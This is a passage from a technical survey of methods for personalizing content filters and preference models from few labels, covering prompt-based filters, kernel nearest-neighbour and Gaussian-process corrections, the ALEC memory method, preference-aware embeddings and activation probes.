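The person could also skip the labelling and write down what they want to hide. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people without programming experience to build a personal filter. First, 37 participants each marked 100 YouTube comments about gun control as "keep" or "remove" to create a test set. They then had 15 minutes with each system, in random order. One system asked them to label comments chosen by uncertainty sampling, another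 let them write keyword rules, and the third let them describe unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4.

The three systems' average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. Accuracy is a weak measure here, though, because participants wanted to remove only 35 comments in 100 on average, so a filter that removed nothing would score 65%. The study therefore focused on precision (the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed), recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught) and the F1 score, which is high only when both are:

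F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompts had a recall 20.5 percentage points higher than labelling and 23.2 points higher than keyword rules. Their F1 score was higher by 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes.

These figures don't show that a description contains more information than a set of labels. The labels were used to train a simple classifier on top of fixed text embeddings, while the descriptions were given to GPT-4, a far more capable model. Participants also pasted example comments into their prompts when they couldn't describe what they meant, and four participants used more than five examples. A fair comparison would give both kinds of input to the same model.

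Participants with a clear general rule in mind found prompts easiest, and one complained about making 50 small decisions just to express a preference. Those who knew what bothered them only when they saw it preferred labelling, which participants overall rated less frustrating and less demanding than the other two methods. But labels can accidentally mislead a system. One participant worried that if all the comments they removed happened to mention Texas, the system might start removing everything about Texas. Prompts depend on how the model interprets their wording. One participant's prompt about harmful descriptions removed the comment "Jessica is the best".

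Examples can also be combined with written rules. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) tested a system that uses a person's labels to improve a written prompt. Sixteen participants started from a deliberately vague prompt, such as political comments that spread hate, and labelled 20 comments, at least ten of which the language model had classified inconsistently. The system grouped the model's mistakes and proposed edits to the prompt. Over three rounds, the participants chose which mistakes to correct, explained what they had meant and picked the edits. For comparison, an automatic method revised the same starting prompt without their help.

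All 16 participants preferred to guide the revisions themselves, but the final filters performed almost equally well on 100 comments that each participant had labelled. Recall was 59.9% with guidance and 59.8% without it, and precision was 71.7% with guidance and 73.2% without it. Participants believed that the filters they had guided had improved more, perhaps because they focused on the few mistakes they cared about or because they had put in effort. One participant reversed some earlier labels during the process, which the automatic method could not account for. Ten YouTube creators later used the system on their own comments for three weeks, and six were still using it or wanted to continue.

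In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published a comparison of two ways to guide the same models in moderating Bluesky posts. The models received either Bluesky's written policy of about 3,000 words or ten past moderation decisions for each category of harm, plus ten safe posts. On the 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts were unsafe, so the difference amounts to about one extra false alarm. Running that model with examples cost 2.7 times as much, largely because many of the example posts contained images. The result depended on which examples the researchers chose, and several weaker models did worse with examples than with the policy.

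Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to personal labels. First, the examples were decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, but the researchers scored the models against their own judgements. They considered only 83.7% of a sample of moderated posts unsafe, so the examples partly taught a different standard from the one in the test. Second, the target was a platform that already had a long written policy, which a private person does not have. Ten short posts also make a much shorter prompt than 3,000 words of rules.

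The case for written rules is strongest when many people must apply the same standard. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read any content policy and decide whether a post breaks it. This takes a great deal of training beforehand, but a moderator can then change the standard by editing the policy, with no new labels or retraining. The paper reports that the model was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas of harm. Two of its authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, so independent tests would be more convincing. The paper explains that platforms write policies for frontline reviewers to leave as little as possible to personal judgement, whereas a system that imitates one person has to predict that judgement.

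When someone can describe their taste only roughly, a few labels may be more useful for checking the description than for replacing it. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, and noise reduces that further. That is very little information for working out a whole standard, but picking the best of eight candidate descriptions takes only three bits.

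## Predicting a person's label from the nearest labelled examples

Suppose a person has marked ten posts as offensive (1) or acceptable (0), and a filter has to judge an eleventh. Nearest-neighbour prediction takes five steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each labelled post and store it with its label.
2. Compute an embedding of the new post with the same network.
3. Calculate the similarity between the new post and each stored post.
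4. Keep the k most similar posts, called the neighbours.
5. Average the neighbours' labels, counting each in proportion to its kernel weight.

If yᵢ is the label of neighbour i and kᵢ is its kernel weight, the last step gives

ŷ = Σ kᵢyᵢ / Σ kᵢ

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the filter can treat anything above 0.5 as offensive. *A similarity-based Bayesian mixture-of-experts model* (2020) gives this average its usual name, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and pairs it with a common choice of weight, the Gaussian kernel:

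kᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ℓ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two embeddings and ℓ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 for an identical post and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. For embeddings scaled to length 1, dᵢ² equals 2 − 2cosᵢ, so cosine similarity is enough to compute the weight.

Suppose the three labelled posts nearest to a new one have cosine similarities to it of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The person found the nearest offensive and the other two acceptable. The prediction then depends on how the three labels are weighted.

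| Weighting | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity itself | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1 | 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.3 | 0.33, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.00005 and two far smaller | 1.00 |

With a narrow kernel, the prediction is the nearest example's label, and widening the kernel moves it towards an unweighted vote among the neighbours. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) weights each neighbour's vote by its similarity score, which makes little difference when the similarities are as close together as they are here.

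A system can also use another method when too few neighbours agree. *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026) labels each question about a company's security by a vote among the nearest labelled examples. If no label gets at least two votes, a language model labels the question instead.

### Preference pairs and swapped options

With preference pairs, a prediction shouldn't depend on which option comes first. If the system gives A a 75% chance of beating B, it should give B a 25% chance of beating A. Datasets often list the preferred option first, which makes every stored label "first option". Any average of those labels then predicts "first option", whichever order the new pair is in.

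One remedy is to represent a pair by the difference between its two embeddings, d = e(A) − e(B), which changes sign when A and B swap places. The system stores each judged pair in both orders, with opposite labels. If dᵢ is the preferred option's embedding minus the rejected one's, the prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = Σ k(d, dᵢ) / Σ [k(d, dᵢ) + k(d, −dᵢ)]

Suppose the only stored pair has a kernel weight of 0.6 in the matching order and 0.2 in the reverse order. The prediction for A over B is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Swapping A and B exchanges the two weights, so the prediction becomes 25%.

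This still allows predictions that go round in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) avoids that by assuming that the person has a hidden score for every option, and that similar options have similar scores. The similarity between a new pair (A, B) and a stored pair (A′, B′) is then

k(A, A′) + k(B, B′) − k(A, B′) − k(B, A′)

If the person preferred A′, and the four similarities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in that order, the total is 1.0, which counts in favour of A. Swapping A and B gives −1.0. If A and B are equally similar to A′ and equally similar to B′, the total is 0, so the old choice gives no reason to prefer either. These totals can be negative, so they don't work as weights in an ordinary average, but they work in the Gaussian process described below.

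Some people may really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives a more general kernel that allows such cycles while still reversing the predicted preference when the two items in a pair are swapped. But with ten pairs, it would be very hard to tell a real cycle from an inconsistent answer.

Subtracting embeddings also tends to remove whatever A and B have in common, including their subject. That helps if someone prefers short answers to everything, since their choice between two answers about recipes can then help predict their choice between two about politics. If they want short answers only about recipes, the system should also multiply each labelled example's weight by the similarity between its prompt and the new one.

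### Correcting the model's own judgement

The averages above ignore what the language model already predicts without any labels. That is wasteful, because most people agree with most other people about a death threat. The alternative is to start from the model's own score, f₀(x), and adjust it by the errors the model made on similar posts:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ kᵢ(yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ)) / (c + Σ kᵢ)

The constant c limits how far a few labels can move the score. Suppose the model scores a new post at 0.70, so it would label the post offensive. The user has labelled three similar posts.

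| Labelled post | User's label | Model's score | Error | Kernel weight | Weight × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.02 |
| Total | | | | 1.0 | −0.56 |

With c = 1, the correction is −0.56/2, or −0.28. The new score is 0.42, so the label changes to acceptable. If the three posts were less similar and each weight were a tenth as large, the correction would be −0.056/1.1, or about −0.05. The score would be about 0.65, and the label wouldn't change. The plain kernel average gives 0.20 in both cases, because dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change the average.

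Hjort (2026), in *Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics*, derives a rule that explains the role of c. Before seeing any data, the statistician guesses the value at x and decides how many observations that guess is worth. The estimate is then a weighted mean of the guess and the local kernel average. If the value being estimated is the model's error and the guess is zero, this rule becomes the correction formula. So c = 1 means the model's judgement counts as much as one label on an identical post.

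*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) provides one estimate of c. A language model predicted how 100 annotators had split over the logical relation between two sentences, and a regression on existing labels estimated how much to trust each prediction. A prediction was worth about five labels. With c = 5, the score in the example is 0.61 and the label stays "offensive". But Lail's model was predicting the opinions of a whole pool of annotators, so its predictions would probably be worth fewer labels when the target is a person with unusual views.

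The correction can also push the score below 0 or above 1. A system can cut the score off at those limits or apply the correction to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If it uses the log-odds, it has to measure the errors differently, because a label of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

Using a language model's judgement sometimes gives worse results than leaving it out. *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026), a system that searches for molecules with useful properties, fits a correction to the difference between a language model's prediction and the measured value. It also checks how well the past measurements fit with and without the language model's prediction, and can drop that prediction altogether. In tests, always using the prediction helped on some sets of molecules and hurt on others. A personal filter could run the same check on its labelled examples, though with only ten labels it would detect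 only a very bad model.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a simpler correction that ignores similarity and fits one offset and one slope to all of a judge's scores. This is the better choice if a person is more tolerant than the model about everything, because every label helps with every new post. In the example, the model's average error is −0.43, which is enough to flip the label. But if the person is tolerant of swearing and strict about racism, a single offset would be too high for one kind of post and too low for the other.

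### Gaussian processes and when to abstain

A Gaussian process gives a probability to every possible scoring function, with smoother functions usually more probable. Before seeing any labels, it has a mean, which can be the model's own score f₀, and a kernel that determines how closely the scores of two posts go together. After n labels, the expected score and its variance are

f(x) = f₀(x) + **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(**y** − **f₀**)

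variance(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**k**

Here **k** lists the similarities between the new post and the labelled ones, K is the table of similarities among the labelled posts, and I is the identity matrix. The vector **y** − **f₀** holds the model's errors, and σ² is the variance of the label noise. *Multimodal Item Scoring for Natural Language Recommendation via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses the first formula, with a mean of zero, to predict a passage's relevance from its embedding.

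The prediction is still a weighted sum of errors. If the three labelled posts in the example are unrelated to each other, and the noise variance equals the variance of the scores before any labels are seen, the Gaussian process also gives 0.42. If the weights are a tenth as large, it gives 0.67 and the simpler formula gives 0.65.

The two methods differ more when the labelled posts resemble each other. For example, two labelled posts might each have a similarity of 0.5 to the new post and an error of −0.6. If they are unrelated, both methods lower the new post's score by 0.30. If they are copies of each other, the simple formula still lowers it by 0.30, but the Gaussian process lowers it by only 0.20 because the second label mostly repeats the first. Labels on ten posts from the same argument give less information than labels on ten different kinds of post, and the Gaussian process accounts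 for this.

The variance measures the remaining uncertainty in the prediction. In the example, the three labels reduce it by only 19%. With weights a tenth as large, they reduce it by 0.2%. If the scores start with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the model's prediction, the flipped label in the first case has a 62% chance of matching the person's usual view, and the unflipped label in the second has a 72% chance. A filter that requires at least an 80% chance before acting would abstain in both cases, and could show the post unfiltered or ask the person about it.

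This variance depends on where the labelled posts are, not on their labels. Unless the system re-estimates the noise, two identical posts reduce the variance equally whether their labels agree or conflict. The variance also excludes the person's own inconsistency, which more labels can't remove.

Lail tested whether a system chooses better items for further labelling if it separates uncertainty that more labels could reduce from disagreement that they can't. Each sentence pair had between zero and ten labels available, and the system could request more for a tenth of the pairs. Choosing the pairs with the most reducible uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the calculation was only slightly better than counting labels. A personal filter could similarly ask about posts that have little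 total kernel weight nearby. This rule is plausible, but Lail used labels for the same item, so the experiment didn't test labels borrowed from neighbours.

The language model's own confidence is a poor substitute. On the same data, its confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, but its predictions were about three times as far from the annotators' answers as sampling noise alone would explain.

Another approach, used in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), is to set the threshold for abstaining on separate human-labelled data, so that the error rate among the answers the model gives stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. This takes more labels than most users will provide. Even if a filter gets all ten test posts right, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 26%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes at least 29 correct answers with no mistakes.

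For preference pairs, a Gaussian process can describe the hidden score of each option, and its starting mean can be the score from a population-level reward model. *LILO* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of choosing A over B, Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / √2λ), where g is the hidden score and λ sets the amount of noise. Because a choice is not a number with bell-shaped noise, the formulas above no longer hold exactly and the system has to use an approximation. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) fits such a model separately for each user. Users rate settings of a wearable robot as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and also compare them in pairs, and the system turns the ratings into further comparisons without extra effort from the user.

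### Choosing k and the kernel width

A small k makes the prediction sensitive to the person's labelling mistakes, and with k = 1 it copies any mistake in the nearest example's label. A vote among three neighbours corrects most of these mistakes, as long as the person would normally judge all three posts the same way. A larger k brings in posts that are less similar to the new one. With equal votes and k = 10, every new post gets the most frequent label among the ten examples, which is the same as a baseline that ignores content.

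The usual way to choose a setting is leave-one-out testing, which hides each label in turn, predicts it from the rest, and keeps the setting that gets the most right. With ten labels, this is close to guesswork. If a setting's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the highest score may be due to chance. The test can also be misleading. If five posts are offensive and five acceptable, hiding any post leaves four with its label and five with the other, so a vote among the remaining nine gets every post wrong, although always giving the same label would score 50%.

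If the developers have data from earlier users, it is safer to choose k and ℓ beforehand on that data and use the same values for everyone. They can also use a rule of thumb that needs no labels. Chen, Ban and Fu set the width of one of their kernels to the median distance between data points. The width can also vary from post to post, for example by matching the distance to the third-nearest neighbour. This always gives a few posts substantial weight, but the weights then don't show whether those posts are far away.

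### Why most new posts have no close neighbour

Suppose a person's judgement of a post depends on several independent traits, such as how rude or how political it is, each measured by a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A labelled post is close to a new post if the two are within 0.1 of each other on every trait. If we ignore the edges of the range, the chance that at least one of ten labelled posts is close falls quickly as traits are added.

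| Number of traits | Chance of a close neighbour among ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 34% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

With five traits, getting back to 89% would take about 7,000 labelled posts. This rapid growth is one form of the curse of dimensionality.

An embedding may contain a thousand numbers. If embeddings that long pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity between two of them would typically be within about 0.03 of zero. The nearest of ten stored posts would have an average similarity of about 0.05, hardly closer than the rest. The problem is less severe with real embeddings, because posts about the same subject cluster together, but it can still matter. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (2026) describes a nearest-neighbour search that did much worse than the existing system, and suggests that its vectors of 4,096 numbers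 were a likely reason, but does not test that explanation.

The plain kernel average doesn't show when every neighbour is far away, because ten tiny weights produce the same prediction as ten large ones in the same proportions. With the correction formula, c dominates the total weight in that case, and the prediction returns to the model's own score. This avoids large errors, but it also means that most new posts get no personal adjustment.

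This caution depends on the kernel width ℓ. When nearly all distances are about equal, setting ℓ to the median distance gives every labelled post a weight of about exp(−½), or 0.61. With ten labels and c = 1, the correction is then about 86% of the model's average error. The method therefore applies nearly the same offset to every new post, regardless of its content, which is not obvious from the formula.

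Nearest-neighbour prediction should work best when similar items recur, as in a moderator's queue full of similar spam. For varied posts it is weak on its own, and with eight labels or fewer it can do little better than guessing. Close neighbours help only if the person tends to judge items with similar embeddings alike.

### ALEC: a memory that guides text generation

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest neighbours to choose what a language model writes. Its method, ALEC, stores scored pieces of text in a memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The feedback came from up to 1,000 calls to a reward model already trained on many people's preferences, rather than from one person's labels.

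To build the memory, the language model writes an answer in chunks of up to 40 or 256 tokens, and the reward model scores the finished answer. ALEC stores an embedding of the text after each chunk, together with a value. The finished text gets the full score, and each earlier stage gets 0.9 times the value of the next. For example, an answer with three chunks and a score of 2 adds the values 1.62, 1.8 and 2. While building the memory, ALEC picks a chunk at random with a probability of 0.3, so that it also tries continuations that don't look best at first.

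Each new entry also changes its neighbours. ALEC moves the value of every neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 towards the new value:

new value of neighbour = old value + 0.5 × (value of new entry − old value) × share of similarity

A neighbour's share of similarity is its cosine similarity divided by the sum of all the neighbours' cosine similarities. If two equally similar neighbours both have a value of 1 and the new entry has a value of 2, each neighbour's value rises to 1.25. Because a new entry can change its neighbours' values, the order in which entries are added matters. ALEC first adds the prompts whose estimated value is high or whose neighbours have very different values.

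When the language model answers a new prompt, it proposes 15 continuations at each step. ALEC estimates the value of each as the average of the five nearest stored values, weighted by cosine similarity. If the best estimate exceeds the second best by more than 0.1 times the standard deviation of the 15 estimates, ALEC picks that continuation. Otherwise, it picks the one to which the language model assigns the highest probability.

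This certainty test is weak. It doesn't check whether the stored texts are close to the new one, and its result stays the same if all the differences between the estimates shrink a thousandfold. If the 15 estimates were random draws from a bell curve, the best one would pass about four times in five. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 only changed the win rate from 60.9% to 60.7%.

Do and colleagues tested ALEC with three open models from 2023. ALEC won on a prompt if the reward model scored ALEC's answer higher than the unguided model's. These are the win rates with chunks of 256 tokens.

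| Task | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 60.9% | 73.4% | 56.9% |
| Helpful answers | 61.6% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Summaries | 52.6% | 51.6% | 55.8% |

ALEC's win rate over the three tasks averaged between 54.9% and 59.8%, depending on the model. With the same budget of 1,000 scores and chunks of this length, no competing method averaged above 52.2%. The competitors included fine-tuning and several methods that train a separate scoring network. ALEC had the highest win rate in five of the nine cases in the table, but never on summaries. With two 13-billion-parameter models, its win rates ranged from 51.4% to 67.1%.

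The memory reproduces only part of the reward model's benefit. Using the reward model itself to choose among Vicuna's answers won 86% to 88% of the time, but this takes far more than 1,000 calls. ALEC achieved about 65% of that gain over an even 50% win rate for harmless answers, 12% for helpful ones and 4% for summaries.

The same reward model was used to give feedback and to pick the winners, so the win rates measure how well the memory imitates that model, not how much people would like the answers. The reward models matched human choices in only 72% to 74% of test pairs. Do and colleagues also used a different language model, Command R+, to compare ALEC with three of its competitors on 200 prompts per task. For helpful answers, ALEC beat one competitor, FUDGE, 53% of the time and lost 11% of the time. For harmless answers, 62% to 79% of the comparisons were draws, and ALEC's wins exceeded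 its losses by only 2 to 6 percentage points.

Other tests varied the number of neighbours and how the memory was updated. With Vicuna, the win rate for harmless answers was 58.9% with one neighbour, 73.4% with five and 65.1% with fifteen. For summaries, one neighbour was best. If the researchers chose five after seeing these results, the 73.4% somewhat overstates how well the method works. Updating the neighbours also seemed to help. With Llama 2, adding entries without changing old ones lowered the win rate for harmless answers from 60.9% to 53.5%.

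Surprisingly, Llama 2 kept part of its advantage when it used the farthest stored texts instead of the nearest. It won 56.0% of the time on helpful answers, compared with 61.6% for the nearest texts, and 52.3% on harmless answers, compared with 60.9%. Similarity clearly helps, but about half of the gain in helpfulness didn't depend on it.

A personal version of ALEC would need the user to score complete answers on a numerical scale. A thousand scores is a hundred times the ten labels in the opening case. Unlike a person, a reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time. Do and colleagues tried a memory built from only 100 samples, and 10,000 samples improved the results for harmless answers by only about 7%. Smaller memories therefore look promising, but Do and colleagues neither tested one with ten samples nor used a single person's scores.

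## Which embeddings carry information about preferences

Suppose a person has accepted the post "Somebody should sack that useless referee" and rejected "Somebody should slap that awful waiter". A new post, "Somebody should slap that useless referee", shares its subject with the accepted post and its call for violence with the rejected one. Standard text embeddings depend heavily on subject and wording, so nearest-neighbour prediction may well copy the wrong label.

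The same thing happens with made-up embeddings of three numbers, where the first two depend on the subject and the third on violence. If the accepted post is (3, 0, −1), the rejected one is (0, 3, 1) and the new one is (3, 0, 1), the new post has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the accepted post and 0.1 to the rejected one. The embedding contains the information the system needs, but the larger subject numbers mostly determine the similarity. A classifier that used only the third number would get all three posts right.

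### Similar wording, opposite opinion

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) distinguishes semantic similarity from preferential similarity, which is high when the same person would endorse both texts. In one example, a statement argues that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" reverses the opinion, but a standard embedding model gives the two versions a similarity of 0.87. A statement that expresses the original opinion in different words has a similarity of only 0.82 to the original.

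They built 875 such cases by having GPT-4o rewrite opinions real people had posted. They also tested the embeddings on real votes and ratings from 1,462 participants in online deliberations. Each test compared two statements that a participant had rated differently, and counted the embedding as right if it placed the preferred statement closer to the participant's own text. Guessing would score 50%.

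| Embedding model | Real votes and ratings | Rewritten statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The rewritten statements are a worst case, because people rarely copy an opponent's sentence and reverse it. They show that these embeddings respond mostly to wording, but they don't show how often a filter would go wrong. The real votes are a better guide to that. Similarity helps a little on those votes, probably because people who share an opinion often express it in similar words.

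Telling an embedding model which opinion to look for doesn't stop it from returning the opposite one. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for it or against it. On one dataset, 39.7% of the arguments the best model returned were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning reduced this to 2%, but on another dataset it raised the share of arguments that took the requested side on the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%. A personal filter could have the same trade-off, since someone may tolerate insults about football but not about religion.

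### Keeping only the useful directions

Blair and colleagues also tried leaving the embedding model unchanged and learning which parts of its output matter. They fitted a linear map L that turns each embedding into 20 numbers, and predicted how much a participant would like a statement from the distance between the two texts:

score = −‖L e(a) − L e(x)‖²

Here a is a text the participant wrote, and x is the statement. Fitting L on participants' votes gives more weight to directions that help predict those votes. In the referee example, L could keep only the third number.

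The linear map raised sentence-T5-XL's accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6% on the real votes and ratings, and from 48.3% to 81.1% on the rewritten statements. Fine-tuning the embedding model on artificial examples helped less with real votes (68.6%) and about as much with the rewritten statements (80.0%). Replacing the linear map with a small neural network lowered accuracy on real votes to 73.5%, presumably because the more flexible model overfitted.

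Blair and colleagues trained one shared map for each of 11 datasets, using votes from many people. They tested it on other participants, using one text by each person and none of that person's votes. About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to match the fine-tuned embedding model. A personal filter could use the 20 numbers instead of the full embedding to find neighbours, but only if other people have already voted on similar material.

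### Linear probes on a frozen model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. Because the model uses these to predict what comes next, they may represent tone, intent or quality as well as subject. A linear probe is a small linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed.

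To fit a probe to preference pairs, the developers run the model on each answer together with its prompt and record the activations h, usually at the last token of one of the middle layers. The probe computes

p(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

and fitting chooses w and b to make p high for preferred answers and low for rejected ones. For a new pair, the system picks the answer with the higher p. The constant b doesn't affect this choice, which depends only on w · (h_A − h_B).

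Cosine similarity weights all directions in an embedding equally. A probe can ignore most of them, but it has to learn which ones from the labels, and ten labels are far too few for that.

One reason to use activations is that they may contain information that the model's written judgement leaves out. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, found that probes gave more accurate judgements than the same model's written answers or the probabilities it assigned to those answers. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that, among models trained on preferences, reward models that apply a linear layer to the activations tend to generalise better than those that derive the reward from the probability of the text, because the latter rely more on superficial token features.

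### Probes compared with asking the model

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) is the most detailed study of preference probes. It covers models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and three standard preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar. In the table, "probe" is the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained version of the model, before any training to follow instructions. "Asked" is the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version when it is given a rubric and asked which answer is better.

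| Model (parameters) | HH-RLHF: probe / asked | UltraFeedback: probe / asked | Nectar: probe / asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 billion) | 57.7% / 49.6% | 62.1% / 50.2% | 75.3% / 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 61.5% / 48.7% | 60.2% / 54.4% | 79.0% / 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 58.2% / 51.2% | 62.6% / 63.4% | 77.7% / 85.0% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | not reported / 47.2% | not reported / 71.2% | not reported / 89.9% |

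Asking the smallest model directly was no more accurate than guessing, even after automatic prompt improvement, while its probe scored well above chance on all three datasets. The probe's advantage disappears in larger models. Gemma's answers were 7 points more accurate than its probe on Nectar, and the 14-billion-parameter model's answers, which used no labels, were more accurate than any of the probes on both Nectar and UltraFeedback. Since GPT-4 produced both datasets' labels, we could expect another capable model to agree with many of them.

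On HH-RLHF, which contains human choices, even the largest model did no better than chance when asked to choose between answers. That model matches 90% of Nectar's labels, so it can compare answers and was probably applying a different standard from the HH-RLHF annotators. Labels are most useful when the standards differ in this way, though the probes gained only 8 to 12 points over guessing.

Galatolo and Beloucif argue that about 60% accuracy is close to the limit for HH-RLHF, because its annotators agree only about 63% of the time. But 63% agreement puts the limit between 63% and 76%, by the same reasoning as for people who contradict their own earlier labels. There is probably room for improvement, since the ordinary reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on a modified version of HH-RLHF did better on helpfulness than any of these probes.

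The probes may also have learned features that correlate with the preference labels, such as an answer's length or signs that a machine wrote it, rather than preference itself. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, most of the mistakes were on pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these pairs are the most subjective, but the same pattern would appear if the probe partly relied on length. They did rule out the possibility that the models had memorised the labels, since a probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar, still reached 78.3% on that dataset.

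All these accuracies are for choosing between two answers. When the probe had to classify a single answer as preferred or rejected, its accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points. A filter that decides whether to hide one post faces this harder task, because it has no second post for comparison.

### Why a large effect size can go with 60% accuracy

The study also reports that the activations of preferred and rejected answers differed by a Cohen's d of 2.63 to 3.75. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the two groups differed on a single, normally distributed measurement, the best cut-off would classify 91% to 97% of the answers correctly (Φ(d/2)), far more than the probes did.

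The figures are compatible because each activation consists of many numbers. One natural way to extend d to this case is to take the distance between the two groups' average activations and divide it by the typical standard deviation of one number. Suppose there are 2,000 numbers and the groups differ by 0.07 standard deviations on each. Any one of them would classify only 51% of answers correctly, but the differences combine to give

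d = √2000 × 0.07 ≈ 3.1

If the numbers varied independently, a classifier could combine them and get 94% of answers right. In practice, activations tend to vary together. If answers vary six times as much along the line between the two averages as they do on a single number, the averages are only 3.1/6, or about 0.5, standard deviations apart along that line. A cut-off on that line classifies about 60% of answers correctly.

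A large d can even arise by chance. Two random samples of 250 answers from the same population will have slightly different averages on each of the 2,000 numbers, which together give a d of about √(2 × 2000/250), or 4. The size of d therefore means little without the value for randomly shuffled labels. Galatolo and Beloucif shuffled the labels in another test, with 250 answers per group, and found a statistically significant difference in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference between preferred and rejected answers therefore appears real, but the probe accuracies better measure how useful it is.

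### Does alignment training erase unusual preferences?

Galatolo and Beloucif also studied PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people around the world, grouping its conversations by the participants' location and age. In the pretrained models, preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations, much as in the standard datasets. After the developers trained the models on instructions and preferences, the gap was much smaller or absent. They conclude that this training erases preferences that differ from the ones it teaches, and that aligned models are therefore poor judges for other populations.

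This claim would be important if true, but the evidence for it is mainly a plot of the activations. The study gives no probe accuracies on PRISM before and after alignment training. A smaller gap between the averages doesn't prove that information was lost, because a probe could use other directions. On the standard datasets, alignment training increased the gap by up to 40%, but probe accuracy changed by only about 2 points in either direction. Until someone publishes the accuracies for PRISM, a developer whose target has unusual tastes could try probes on both the pretrained and aligned versions of a model, if the weights of both have been released.

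### From 500 labels to a fine-tuned model

The probes in the main experiments learned from 500 labels, 50 times as many as in the opening case. A probe then labelled up to 50,000 new pairs, and Galatolo and Beloucif fine-tuned the language model on those pairs. Only the labelling step leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The extra pairs helped. A test on HH-RLHF compared this process with fine-tuning directly on the 500 original pairs, using another language model to choose between the results. The model trained on the probe's labels won more often for four of the five models tested. For the largest, it won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%, with the rest tied. Direct fine-tuning caught up once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

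Using a language model to pick the winners weakens this test, because such models matched human choices poorly on HH-RLHF. A small check with four human annotators gave results in broadly the same direction, but it covered only a few of the trained models.

In a further test, the probe learned from 500 labels by PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight comparisons, the resulting model gave answers closer to the ones this group had preferred than a model trained on all the group's labels did. But closeness was measured by the cosine similarity of standard sentence embeddings, which reflects subject and wording more than opinion.

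Galatolo and Beloucif also varied the number of labels from 10 to 1,000. The fine-tuned models began to improve noticeably only after about 100 labels, and the gains were small beyond 500. A probe trained from scratch is therefore a poor choice for the person with ten labelled posts, and is better suited to a group that can label a few hundred examples together.

### Activation Reward Models

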